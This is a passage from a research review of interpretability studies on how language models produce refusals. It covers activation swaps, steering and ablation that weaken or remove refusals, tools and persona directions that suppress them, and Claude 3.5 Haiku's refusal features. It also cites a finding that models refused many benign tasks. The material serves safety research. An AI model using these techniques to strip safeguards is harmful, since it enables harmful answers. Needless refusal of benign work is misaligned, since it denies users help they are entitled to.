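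For the main result, Reblitz-Richardson varied the subspace's rank, which is the number of directions in it. The directions were the main ways in which activations differed between paired moral and neutral texts, ordered by how much of the variation they explained. Reblitz-Richardson then combined the 23 pairs with 19 new ones.

| Directions | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal, 42 pairs (95% interval) | Original 23 pairs | New 19 pairs |
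|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Transfer to moral judgement kept rising as the subspace grew, while transfer to refusal stopped rising after three directions. The single harm direction transferred 0.33 on the combined pairs. Reblitz-Richardson had decided in advance to treat values within 0.10 of each other as the same level. By this standard, 0.24 matches 0.33, though 0.22, at eight directions, narrowly misses. Reblitz-Richardson therefore concludes that OLMo's refusal signal responds to a narrow harm signal. The additional moral directions carry information that affects the model's judgement, but this information seems to make no further difference to refusal.

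The paper summarises the pattern with a formula that has one adjustable number:

transfer to refusal ≈ min(0.25, transfer to judgement).

This predicts 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, close to the measured values. But three of the four measurements lie on the flat part of the curve, where any constant near 0.25 would fit well, so the formula adds little to the observation that the curve is flat.

### Harm or something else

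The result is good evidence that widening the moral subspace did not add much to the refusal signal. It is weaker evidence that the signal represents harm, because copying the harm direction reproduced only a third of the full swap's effect. The other two thirds came from differences between the matched requests that this direction doesn't capture. Reblitz-Richardson's observation that most of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace can't explain those two thirds, because the harm swap copied the whole direction.

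The matched requests differ in vocabulary as well as in harm. In the pair about an employer's money, one request mentions embezzling and getting caught, while the other mentions honesty and clean records. Some of the remaining effect may come from these differences in wording, or from a representation of harm that needs several directions.

The paper also argues that almost all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal comes from harm, because the moral subspace and the harm direction changed the refusal signal by nearly the same amount (−0.028 and −0.026). But two parts of an activation can have equally large effects without overlapping. Removing the harm direction from the moral subspace is a better test, and the rest of the subspace still changed the signal by −0.013, nearly half the original effect. If the effects are additive, harm accounts for only a little over half of the subspace's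 effect. This split is uncertain because −0.013 is smaller than the 0.024 that the experiment could reliably detect, although its 95% interval excludes zero.

It is also unclear how much the later directions have to do with morality. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much of the average difference between moral and neutral texts each subspace contains. The figure was 0.97 with one direction and 0.99 with 16. But adding directions to a subspace can never lower this figure, so it would have stayed at 0.97 or above even if the other 15 were unrelated to morality. The first direction, which accounts for nearly all of the average difference, had almost no effect on either refusal or judgement. The effect on judgement therefore came mostly from directions that can't be linked to morality using this check.

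The random controls show that copying a few arbitrary directions doesn't have the same effect, but they are a weak test. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a subspace of 16 random directions would contain, on average, only 0.4% of the squared length of the difference between two activations. A stronger control would use the 16 main directions from another contrast, such as positive and negative sentiment. If copying those directions affected judgement just as much, the rising curve would reflect how much activations vary along the copied directions rather than their moral content.

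### Sample size and changes to the analysis

The difference between the two curves is less certain than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral subspace's share of the full effect was 0.21 higher for judgement than for refusal, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so this comparison doesn't establish that the moral subspace matters more for judgement. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs, and gives no interval for the gap between the curves at any particular rank.

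Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the shape of the refusal curve, arguing that the curve's intervals exclude both zero and the judgement curve. This is true with 8 and 16 directions, but with 3 the interval reaches 0.48 and so includes the judgement value of 0.46. The judgement values also have some error, which Reblitz-Richardson does not account for in this argument.

The replication supports the refusal curve but didn't retest the judgement curve. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 48 new pairs and kept the 19 on which the model's unmodified responses differed as required. These 19 gave a similar flat curve, but were too few on their own to classify the result. All the analyses took their judgement values from one shared set of pairs, so those values are the same for the original, new and combined data. A stronger replication would measure both curves on the same new pairs.

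The public record makes the conclusion easier to evaluate. Reblitz-Richardson committed the main rules in advance and recorded later changes with dates. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes how the interpretation changed:

- With 11 pairs, the conclusion was that refusal used features outside the moral subspace, because one swap had a detectable effect and another did not.
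- With 23 pairs and a comparison of shares instead of detection, the conclusion weakened to the moral subspace transferring less to refusal than the full swap did.
- The rank sweep then led to the conclusion about harm.

The rank sweep was therefore a later addition, and the original 23 pairs had already informed the previous conclusion, so only the 19 new pairs were a fresh test of the flat curve. Reblitz-Richardson had also predicted from a power calculation that 42 pairs would be too few to resolve the difference in shares. All the evidence comes from one research program, and nobody outside it has repeated the sweep.

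### A refusal signal is not a refusal

The sweep measures movement along the refusal direction, not written refusals. This was partly unavoidable because OLMo seldom refused the requests that Reblitz-Richardson had written to test its response to increasingly harmful intentions. It refused the most severe ones only about 17% of the time.

Reblitz-Richardson sees the low rate as further support for the harm account, since a model that responds to surface signs of harm might miss harmful intent in plain wording. But OLMo refused 57% to 62% of another set of harmful requests, depending on the test setup, so the 17% rate may reflect the particular requests as much as the model. Testing the swaps on pairs from the second set would let the researcher count refusals directly.

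The signal and the replies may not change together, as a separate experiment suggests. Reblitz-Richardson removed single directions from OLMo's layer 16 while the model answered 100 harmful requests.

| Direction removed | Refusals | Newly refused | Newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | | |
| Refusal | 78 | 33 | 17 |
| Moral judgement | 74 | 12 | 0 |
| Random (each of five) | 62 | 0 | 0 |

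Removing the refusal direction changed half of the decisions, some to refusal and some away from it, and the total number of refusals rose. A lower value along this direction at layer 16 therefore doesn't reliably mean that OLMo is less likely to refuse. Removing the direction by editing the model's weights instead did eliminate refusals.

The moral judgement result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the harm account. If moral judgement had no influence on refusal, removing its direction shouldn't have caused 12 new refusals. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the direction carries moral information that normally discourages refusal, or just happens to overlap with whatever controls the decision. One way to tell would be to check whether the 12 requests were already close to the border between refusal and compliance.

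In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found a similar gap between internal effects and replies. Frank swapped the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step, between the sensitive and ordinary prompts in each of 120 pairs. The prompts covered political censorship as well as harmful requests. Frank measured how much less probability the model assigned to the ordinary prompt's continuation after the sensitive prompt.

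In each of three models, one head had an effect when swapped in either direction. Replacing its output on the sensitive prompt closed 1.1% to 8.5% of the gap, and adding its output from the sensitive prompt to the ordinary one reproduced 0.3% to 3.3% of the gap. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was about 70 times what random sign changes in the data produced on average, so it was probably real, though tiny. But when Frank disabled the corresponding head in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Disabling 26 heads across several layers reduced the number of refusals to 18.

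Single heads can be expected to have small effects if many components contribute to a refusal. In OLMo, the most important head accounted for about 12% of the attention heads' specific contribution to the refusal direction, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Swapping a subspace of the combined activation has an advantage over swapping heads one at a time because it can capture effects spread over many heads.

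### Comparing OLMo with three other models

Reblitz-Richardson also ran partial swaps on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first attempt with Llama used layer 16, the same layer as for OLMo, and failed. The swaps moved the refusal signal up for some pairs and down for others, with no consistent pattern. They did move the judgement signal consistently, so the swaps themselves were working.

One reason was that Llama refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so the refusal signal may have been close to its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson then tried 36 pairs at a severity where Llama refused about half the time. Adding harmful content at layer 16 now raised the refusal signal. Removing it still had no consistent effect at layer 16, but lowered the signal at layers 8, 12 or 14. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16 and therefore compares the models at layer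 12.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement | Harm direction alone, transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |

Llama's refusal signal appears to depend on broad moral content. The moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the full effect on refusal, slightly more than the 0.79 for judgement and well above the 0.59 for the harm direction. This fits the earlier finding that removing the refusal direction impaired Llama's moral judgement but not OLMo's.

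To test whether Llama's moral directions simply contain a more complex representation of harm, Reblitz-Richardson built a harm subspace with four directions. This subspace accounted for 21% of the moral directions that raise Llama's refusal signal, while four directions based on sentiment accounted for 24%. This makes harm alone an unlikely explanation, but suggests that some of the apparently moral content might be as general as positive or negative sentiment.

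The contrast with OLMo depends heavily on the layer. OLMo's transfer to judgement exceeds its transfer to refusal by 0.42 at layer 16, but by only 0.10 at layer 12. The paper still classifies OLMo as responding narrowly to harm at layer 12, yet it calls Qwen unresolved even though Qwen's difference is slightly larger, at 0.12. The paper gives no intervals for the transfer values at layer 12, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that other layers between 8 and 14 would have been equally reasonable for Llama. The clearest difference at layer 12 is that the moral subspace accounts for about twice as much of the effect on refusal in Llama as in OLMo.

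Qwen's result comes from only 19 pairs. Its transfer to refusal is 0.54 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.69). The whole interval is above the 0.38 for the harm direction, so Qwen's refusal signal probably depends on more than that one direction. The interval for the gap between judgement and refusal, −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero, so it isn't clear whether refusal uses as much of the moral subspace as judgement does.

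For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence is only correlational. While the model writes its reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace that is unrelated to harm. Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the swaps that could test for a causal effect. Removing any single direction failed to eliminate the model's refusals without making its replies incoherent, so swapping a small subspace may not work well either.

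One model appears to use broad moral content, one appears to use little of it, and two cases are uncertain, so these results don't support a general rule about what refusals depend on. The models also differ in size, training data and whether they reason before answering, and any of these could explain the different results.

### Swapping between prompts with the same meaning

The two requests in each matched pair differ in harmfulness, so swapping activations between them changes both the harmfulness of the content and the refusal signal. A complementary approach is to swap activations between two prompts that convey the same harmful message, only one of which the model refuses. This can show what affects refusal when the meaning stays the same.

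Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, did this with Qwen3.5-VL-27B and found 13 such cases among 108 sets of matched prompts. For each case, they took the activations on the refused prompt, at layer 52 of 64 and over the last 21 tokens, and subtracted the activations on the prompt the model had not refused. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it processed the prompt it had not refused. This made the model refuse in 12 of the 13 cases, whereas adding random directions of the same size restored no refusals.

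Unlike the OLMo sweep, this experiment counted written refusals. It shows that the activations at layer 52 carried enough information to determine the refusal in these cases, even though the prompt's text stayed the same. But adding the whole difference is equivalent to a full swap, so the result doesn't identify a concept by itself. The layer is also late in the network, so its activations may already reflect a decision the model made earlier. The refusal returned in 12 of only 13 cases, all of which Xu and colleagues selected because the model had treated the two prompts differently. The result is therefore evidence about this kind of failure and can't give a rate for matched prompts in general.

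## Results under reasoning, tools, personas and in production models

Most of the experiments described so far examined how an open model with 2 to 9 billion parameters began its reply to a single prompt. Many people now use models that reason at length before answering, operate tools or play an assigned role, and outside researchers can't inspect most commercial models. Even the four open models in the swapping experiments differed in what their refusals seemed to depend on, so findings from one setting may not hold in another.

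### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and that text becomes part of its input, so a refusal could depend on the written reasoning as well as on the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason.

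They computed two refusal directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. One direction came from the end of the user's turn, before the reasoning, and the other from the marker that closes the reasoning. They then steered the model away from refusal on 100 other harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Direction used for steering | Reasoning | Requests no longer refused |
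|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From before the reasoning | Original | 39% |
| From after the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| From before the reasoning | Removed | 70% |
| From before the reasoning | Rewritten by the steered model | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

The directions from before and after the reasoning had similar effects when the reasoning stayed fixed, and the gap of four requests in 100 could easily be chance. But similar rates don't show that the directions are the same, and Yang and colleagues don't report the angle between them or whether both changed the model's response to the same requests. All later tests used only the direction from before the reasoning.

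Researchers can analyse the written reasoning as a mediator, which is convenient because they can hold it fixed or copy it exactly. Steering had a total effect of 94 percentage points. Its direct effect, with the reasoning held at its original wording, was 39 points, and its indirect effect, from the steered reasoning alone, was 48 points. If these two effects were independent, together they would stop about 68% of refusals (1 − 0.61 × 0.52). The higher observed rate suggests that the model answered many requests only when both changes were made.

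Yang and colleagues interpret the 70% rate as evidence that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. However, they don't report how often the unsteered model refuses without its reasoning. If removing the reasoning makes even the unsteered model refuse much less often, some of the increase from 39% to 70% would not be due to the reasoning counteracting the steering.

They also noticed that the original reasoning emphasised ethical objections, which the steered reasoning left out. They didn't check this pattern across all the samples or test whether deleting the objections changes the answer. That test would show whether the answer depends on the arguments themselves or on other features of the text.

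Phrase matching detected only 36% of this model's refusals in a check against 50 hand-labelled replies, compared with 84% for a version of the Llama Guard classifier. The classifier makes enough errors that small differences are unreliable, but these errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 39% versus 94%. The bigger limitation is that all the results come from one model.

### Requests that come with tools

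A model with access to tools can send an email or delete a file by writing a structured command that other software carries out. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tests whether tool use changes refusals in eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies a matching set of tools for each task, and changed the setting from conversation to tool use in steps.

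They began with ordinary conversation, then added a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous agent. Next they showed the model the tools but asked for an answer in prose, and finally they asked it to use the tools. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Asked to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
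| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt had little consistent effect, but making the tools visible produced 35% to 88% of the total drop. The agent prompt told the model to act through tools, which conflicted with the request for prose. Without this instruction, visible tools still accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

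The results with and without tools aren't perfectly comparable, because a language model judged the conversational replies, whereas with tools the researchers checked whether the model called the harmful function. The conversational rates may also include a general reluctance to take on such tasks, since the paper's breakdown of reasons implies that the models refused 23% to 61% of benign tasks in conversation, even excluding replies that only mentioned a lack of tools.

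The evidence suggests that the models could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, so a failure to do so probably doesn't explain the drop. A harm direction from conversation separated the two kinds of request in the tool setting with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, and a direction from the tool setting separated them in conversation with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.94. Each direction worked in the other setting even though the cosine similarity between them was only 0.22 to 0.71.

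The researchers also tested how well a refusal axis from one tool condition predicts refusals in another. In one condition the tools were only visible, and in the other the researchers asked the model to use them. The AUROC across conditions was 0.78 to 1.00, close to the 0.81 to 1.00 for each axis in its own condition. Because both conditions involved tools, this result doesn't show that a refusal axis transfers from conversation to tool use.

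The researchers could compute a conversational refusal axis only for Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They measured its similarity to the tool axis as a fraction of the highest similarity the data allowed. This fraction fell with layer depth, from 0.66 to 0.40 in Ministral and from 0.54 to 0.25 in Llama. Refusals in conversation and with tools may therefore share less in later layers, but two models are too few to show how general this is.

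The researchers favor the explanation that tools raise the level of perceived harm at which a model refuses. When they compared requests with similar scores along a harm direction, the models refused less often when they had tools. The gap was widest for the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. This is a correlation, so something else about the tool setting could affect refusals without changing how the model uses its representation of harm.

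To look for causes, the researchers identified neurons in four late layers that contributed more to the harm direction in one setting than in the other. They then replaced these neurons' activity with its average on benign requests. When they replaced sets of at least 800 neurons, each setting's own neurons affected its harm score more than the other setting's neurons did, and more than random neurons with similar overall contributions. This held in all seven models other than GPT-OSS. The pattern was not consistent for attention heads or in GPT-OSS, which sends each token through only some of its components.

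This is evidence that models compute harm in partly different ways in the two settings, but the experiment measured harm scores, not refusals. In a separate test that measured refusals, ablating a refusal direction stopped them at a lower ablation strength in the tool setting than in conversation. This held in every model where refusals broke down measurably in both settings. The paper calls this result suggestive, because the direction may fit one setting better than the other.

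Most of the tests used a single exchange. In a rougher comparison with tasks that ran over several turns, refusal rates differed by an average of 6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Llama-3.1-8B differed much more, refusing 7.5% of requests in a single exchange and 31.6% over several turns. The researchers also tested 250 scenarios in which a user asked the model to reveal someone's private information. Tools reduced refusals here too, from 99.6% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, though the reduction in GPT-OSS was small enough to be due to chance.

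### A persona that suppresses refusals

Developers and users often tell a model to adopt a character, or persona. Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a model first computes a refusal, and its persona then determines whether the refusal reaches the reply. They tested this on 313 harmful prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers built a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between average activations under system prompts asking for full answers and under prompts asking for evasive ones. They added this direction at layer 20, then tried to restore refusals by either adding the refusal direction or removing the persona direction at some layer.

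| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
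| Persona, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery at layer 20, which Zhong and Li emphasise, is the least informative result. They removed the persona direction immediately after adding it, before it could affect any later layer, so the removal mostly cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect because they hadn't added it yet.

In Llama, removing the persona at layer 22 restored most refusals, although two more layers had already processed it. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half. The added direction therefore has much of its effect in this part of the network or later. Given the random control, general disturbance is unlikely to explain the recovery.

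This doesn't establish where a persona normally acts. A direction added at layer 20 can't influence earlier layers. A real system prompt is present from the start, so it could affect how the model judges a request much earlier. A better test would be to give the model a compliant system prompt and remove the persona direction at different layers, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged.

Zhong and Li also point out that adding the refusal direction restored refusals at layer 22 but not at layer 14. If the persona acts after the model has computed the refusal, it could suppress an early boost to refusal. But almost all of Llama's replies to the early boost counted as harmful and not as refusals, even though another judge gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 for harmful information. As Zhong and Li acknowledge, the boost may have caused a different kind of failure.

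Their scoring makes other results hard to interpret too. They detected refusals by searching for listed phrases and called a reply "degenerate" if it was neither a refusal nor harmful, so the label could cover both nonsense and safe answers. It was applied to 56.2% of Llama's replies with only the persona added, and to 25.9% of Qwen's replies without any intervention. Some of the Qwen replies were probably refusals that used none of the listed phrases, which Howard and colleagues found to be common in the same model.

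The term "persona" may also be too strong. The compliant system prompts discourage refusals and warnings, while some of the opposing ones explicitly tell the model to refuse, so the resulting direction could represent an instruction to answer, with little connection to the model's character. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it wasn't equivalent to subtracting the refusal direction. But later layers could still process the two as opposing signals.

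Zhong and Li also extracted directions for eight other traits, including patience and hostility, but didn't test whether these affect refusals. If only the compliant persona suppressed refusals, the effect would probably come from the instruction to answer.

### Refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed evidence from a production model, meaning one that a company offers to the public, concerns Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) studies it with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder approximates the outputs of the model's MLP layers with a dictionary of features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. Researchers can then estimate how strongly one feature contributes to another.

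The researchers asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It refused because the mixture produces a toxic gas, although it was willing to advertise either product separately. The researchers traced the strongest contributions backwards from the "I" in "I apologize".

Features for the two products contributed to features for the danger of mixing them. These contributed to more general features for harmful requests, which in turn contributed to features for refusing and for beginning a refusal with "I". Features representing a conversation between a person and an assistant supported the same chain and, together with the refusal features, inhibited features for warning the user.

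The researchers tested this account by suppressing three groups of features:

- **The danger of mixing the products:** the refusal and warning features weakened, and the model wrote the advertisement. It added a warning later, probably because the researchers hadn't altered its processing of the product names in its own reply.
- **Harmful requests in general:** the model didn't refuse immediately but wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement.
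- **The conversation between a person and an assistant:** the model opened with a warning instead of its usual refusal.

The first two results together are good evidence that the specific features feed the general ones. Suppressing the features for the specific danger affected the whole chain, while suppressing the general features left the model able to warn about the danger. The results also resemble Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal, because the model could still respond to the danger after it stopped refusing.

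However, these tests used one prompt, and the researchers set the features to between −2 and −3 times their original strength instead of just switching them off. Those values may be far from anything the model normally produces. The researchers also didn't try a downstream rescue, which would restore the general features while suppressing the specific ones.

The estimated connections between features indicate that features for other harms, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals, all contributed to a general harmful-request feature. Most of the specific harm features were active mainly in ordinary text of the kind used in early training, while the general ones were active mainly in conversations where a user asked for something harmful. The researchers suggest that a model first learns about many separate harms, and that later training connects them to a general feature that triggers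 refusals.

This resembles the pattern Yeo and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama, except that here a general representation of harm comes before the decision to refuse. Their tests left that possibility open. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on early training data, which supports the concern about using base-model dictionaries to study chat models.

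The researchers traced 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench to look for a wider pattern. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these fell into several loose groups. This is consistent with refusal involving more than a single direction, but the researchers did not ablate the groups to see what each one does.

Refusals to answer factual questions worked differently in the same model. Features for being unable to answer were active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppressed them. When the researchers strengthened the features for familiar names, the model guessed which sport an unfamiliar person played instead of saying it didn't know. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse a question about Michael Jordan, even at strengths that disrupted its output. The identified features therefore explain only part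 of this behaviour.

### Current models and changing research priorities

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists it as that model's predecessor, and Anthropic has since developed much more capable models. This report cites no 2026 system card that describes interventions on refusal features in a current model, although one may exist, so it is uncertain whether the chain from specific to general harm has survived later changes in training.

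Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). Both teams could still study refusals, but they now seem less likely to produce a full account of how a current model generates them.

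One of Lindsey's reasons may also limit how far the DeepSeek result generalises. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model also decided whether to refuse without writing the decision out, changing its written reasoning might have little effect on its refusals, and researchers would have to look for the cause in its activations.

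## How causal tests on refusals can mislead

An intervention on a model's activations can miss a real cause of refusals or produce an effect that plays no part in ordinary refusals. Some of these errors come from a study's details, such as its choice of prompts. Others come from intervening itself and can affect steering, ablation and swapping.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

In the earlier example, the model refuses if either of two representations, A or B, is active. A harmful request might activate both, or B might be a backup that becomes active only when A is inactive.

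| Switches held off | If both are normally on | If B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| A | Refuses | Refuses |
| B | Refuses | Refuses |
| A and B | Answers | Answers |

Copying one switch's value from a harmless request fails in the same way as removing it.

Gradients can miss these switches too. Suppose switches A and B have strengths a and b, from 0 to 1, and the probability of refusal is a + b − ab. Its derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when B is fully on. Attribution patching therefore gives each switch a score of zero when both are fully on. Integrated gradients instead gives each a score of ½, because the derivative averages ½ as both switches move from 0 to 1 together. But it can't detect a backup, which is off on both the harmful and the harmless request, so there is no difference in strength to multiply by the derivative.

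*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports backups of this kind in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had found sets of sparse autoencoder features whose joint ablation made the models give harmful answers to prompts they normally refused. But 77 of Llama's 110 features and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 were inactive on prompts for which they had seemed critical. When the researchers ablated only the active features instead of the full sets, the number of harmful answers to 861 prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already inactive, so some of the inactive features must have become active once the others were ablated.

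As a control, the researchers ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Llama then gave no harmful answers and Gemma gave five. This control is stricter than the random sets Yeo and colleagues used, which were probably mostly inactive features.

It is less clear that the silent features are backups for refusal in particular. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at system tokens, nearly always at the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the user's request, so a feature active there can't represent what the request asks for. The study also counted only harmful answers, so a garbled reply scored the same as a refusal. The newly active features may sometimes have garbled the reply instead of restoring the refusal.

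The evidence from Gemma is better than the evidence from Llama. When the researchers strengthened the features at the opening marker, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths refused to discuss it. Llama only produced broken sentences containing "no".

The remedy is to remove candidates together and record the activations again after each removal. The compute needed grows quickly, since 20 features make 190 pairs and a dictionary of 32,768 features makes about 537 million. Comparing the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect takes less compute. For the two switches, the separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1. If refusal required both switches, each removal would stop it, so the separate effects would add up to 2 while the joint effect would still be 1. In the OLMo experiment, the effects of the moral subspace and of everything outside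 it roughly added up to the full effect, so the results show little sign of either pattern.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering tests can mislead because many different vectors succeed. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three ways of making a refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first took the usual difference between average activations. The second trained a vector to make example replies more likely, and the third trained one to favour one reply over the other in pairs where only one reply was a refusal. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

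To see how the vectors worked, Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the steering effect, then kept the most important connections at their steered values and reset the rest. In Gemma, keeping about 900 of the 8,790 connections steered preserved 85% of the effect.

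The three vectors worked through mostly the same connections. When Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller set of connections for one vector with a larger set for another, the larger set contained about 90% or more of the smaller one. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's connections, whereas random sets twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

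This makes it risky to infer a concept from a vector's success. Suppose later layers respond to only one direction, u, and a researcher extracts two vectors,

0.5u + 0.87p and 0.5u + 0.87q,

where p represents fraud, q represents violence, and u, p and q are perpendicular. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.25, but adding either one moves the activation equally far along u. The researcher might name them "fraud" and "violence" after the prompts they came from, although neither concept contributed to the refusals.

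Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set about 85% of each vector's numbers to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen3-8B and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the effect. Cutting one Llama vector to 9 of its 3,072 numbers reduced its effect by about 5 percentage points on a test set of harmful prompts. These percentages overstate how much of each vector was removed, because the numbers in a vector aren't equally large. If they follow a bell curve, the largest fifth account for about 65% of the squared length. Simply keeping the largest fifth also preserved most of the effect.

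Another test examined attention, which uses scores to determine which tokens to draw on and values to carry information from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, compared with 64% for freezing the values. The effect therefore depended mostly on changes in what information the model moved, and little on changes in which tokens it came from.

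An ordinary refusal may depend more on attention scores than a steered one does. Without steering, the model has to find the harmful part of the request and carry a signal from there to the reply. Cheng and colleagues made both steps unnecessary by adding the steering vector at every token.

The vectors also seem to mix the concepts of harm and refusal. When Cheng and colleagues translated a vector's contribution through individual attention heads into words, they found terms for harm, such as "malignant", alongside terms for refusal, such as "forbidden". They selected these terms from the top 20 for each head, so the evidence is only suggestive. Labeling individual features isn't much more reliable. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, labels based on the types of harmful prompt that activated a feature matched the majority view of three human annotators only 13% of the time.

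It is also uncertain whether the shared connections are specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal vectors, at one layer per model. If a vector for cheerfulness used the same connections, they would probably be general routes through that part of the network. A more useful way to test whether a vector is named correctly is to check whether steering with it changes something else that the named concept should affect, as Zhao and colleagues did with reply inversion.

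### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering can also put a model into a state that it never reaches by itself. *Causal Abstraction* describes an extreme case, in which part of an activation has the same value for every input. Swapping this part between prompts could never change the reply, but steering could give it a new value and perhaps cause a refusal. A researcher would then know how to control the model without knowing how it reasons. Che and Li compared natural and extreme feature values and showed how much this can matter in practice.

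Swaps use values from real prompts, but they can still produce artificial states, because no prompt may produce the combination. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input x and three hidden units:

- The first unit copies x, but the output ignores it.
- The second unit is always 0, but the output would include twice its value.
- The third unit copies x and passes it to the output.

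The hidden activation is therefore (x, 0, x), and the network returns x by way of the third unit. Now run it with x = 1 and swap in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the activation becomes

(1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) ≈ (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the researcher had replaced x. But the swap worked by switching on the second unit, which no input does. The difference between the runs came from the first unit, and the second unit changed the output. In a refusal experiment, the first unit might correspond to a record of the topic that later layers don't use. The swap would make this record appear to cause refusals.

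Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model incomplete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They trained a direction so that swapping activations along it would make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

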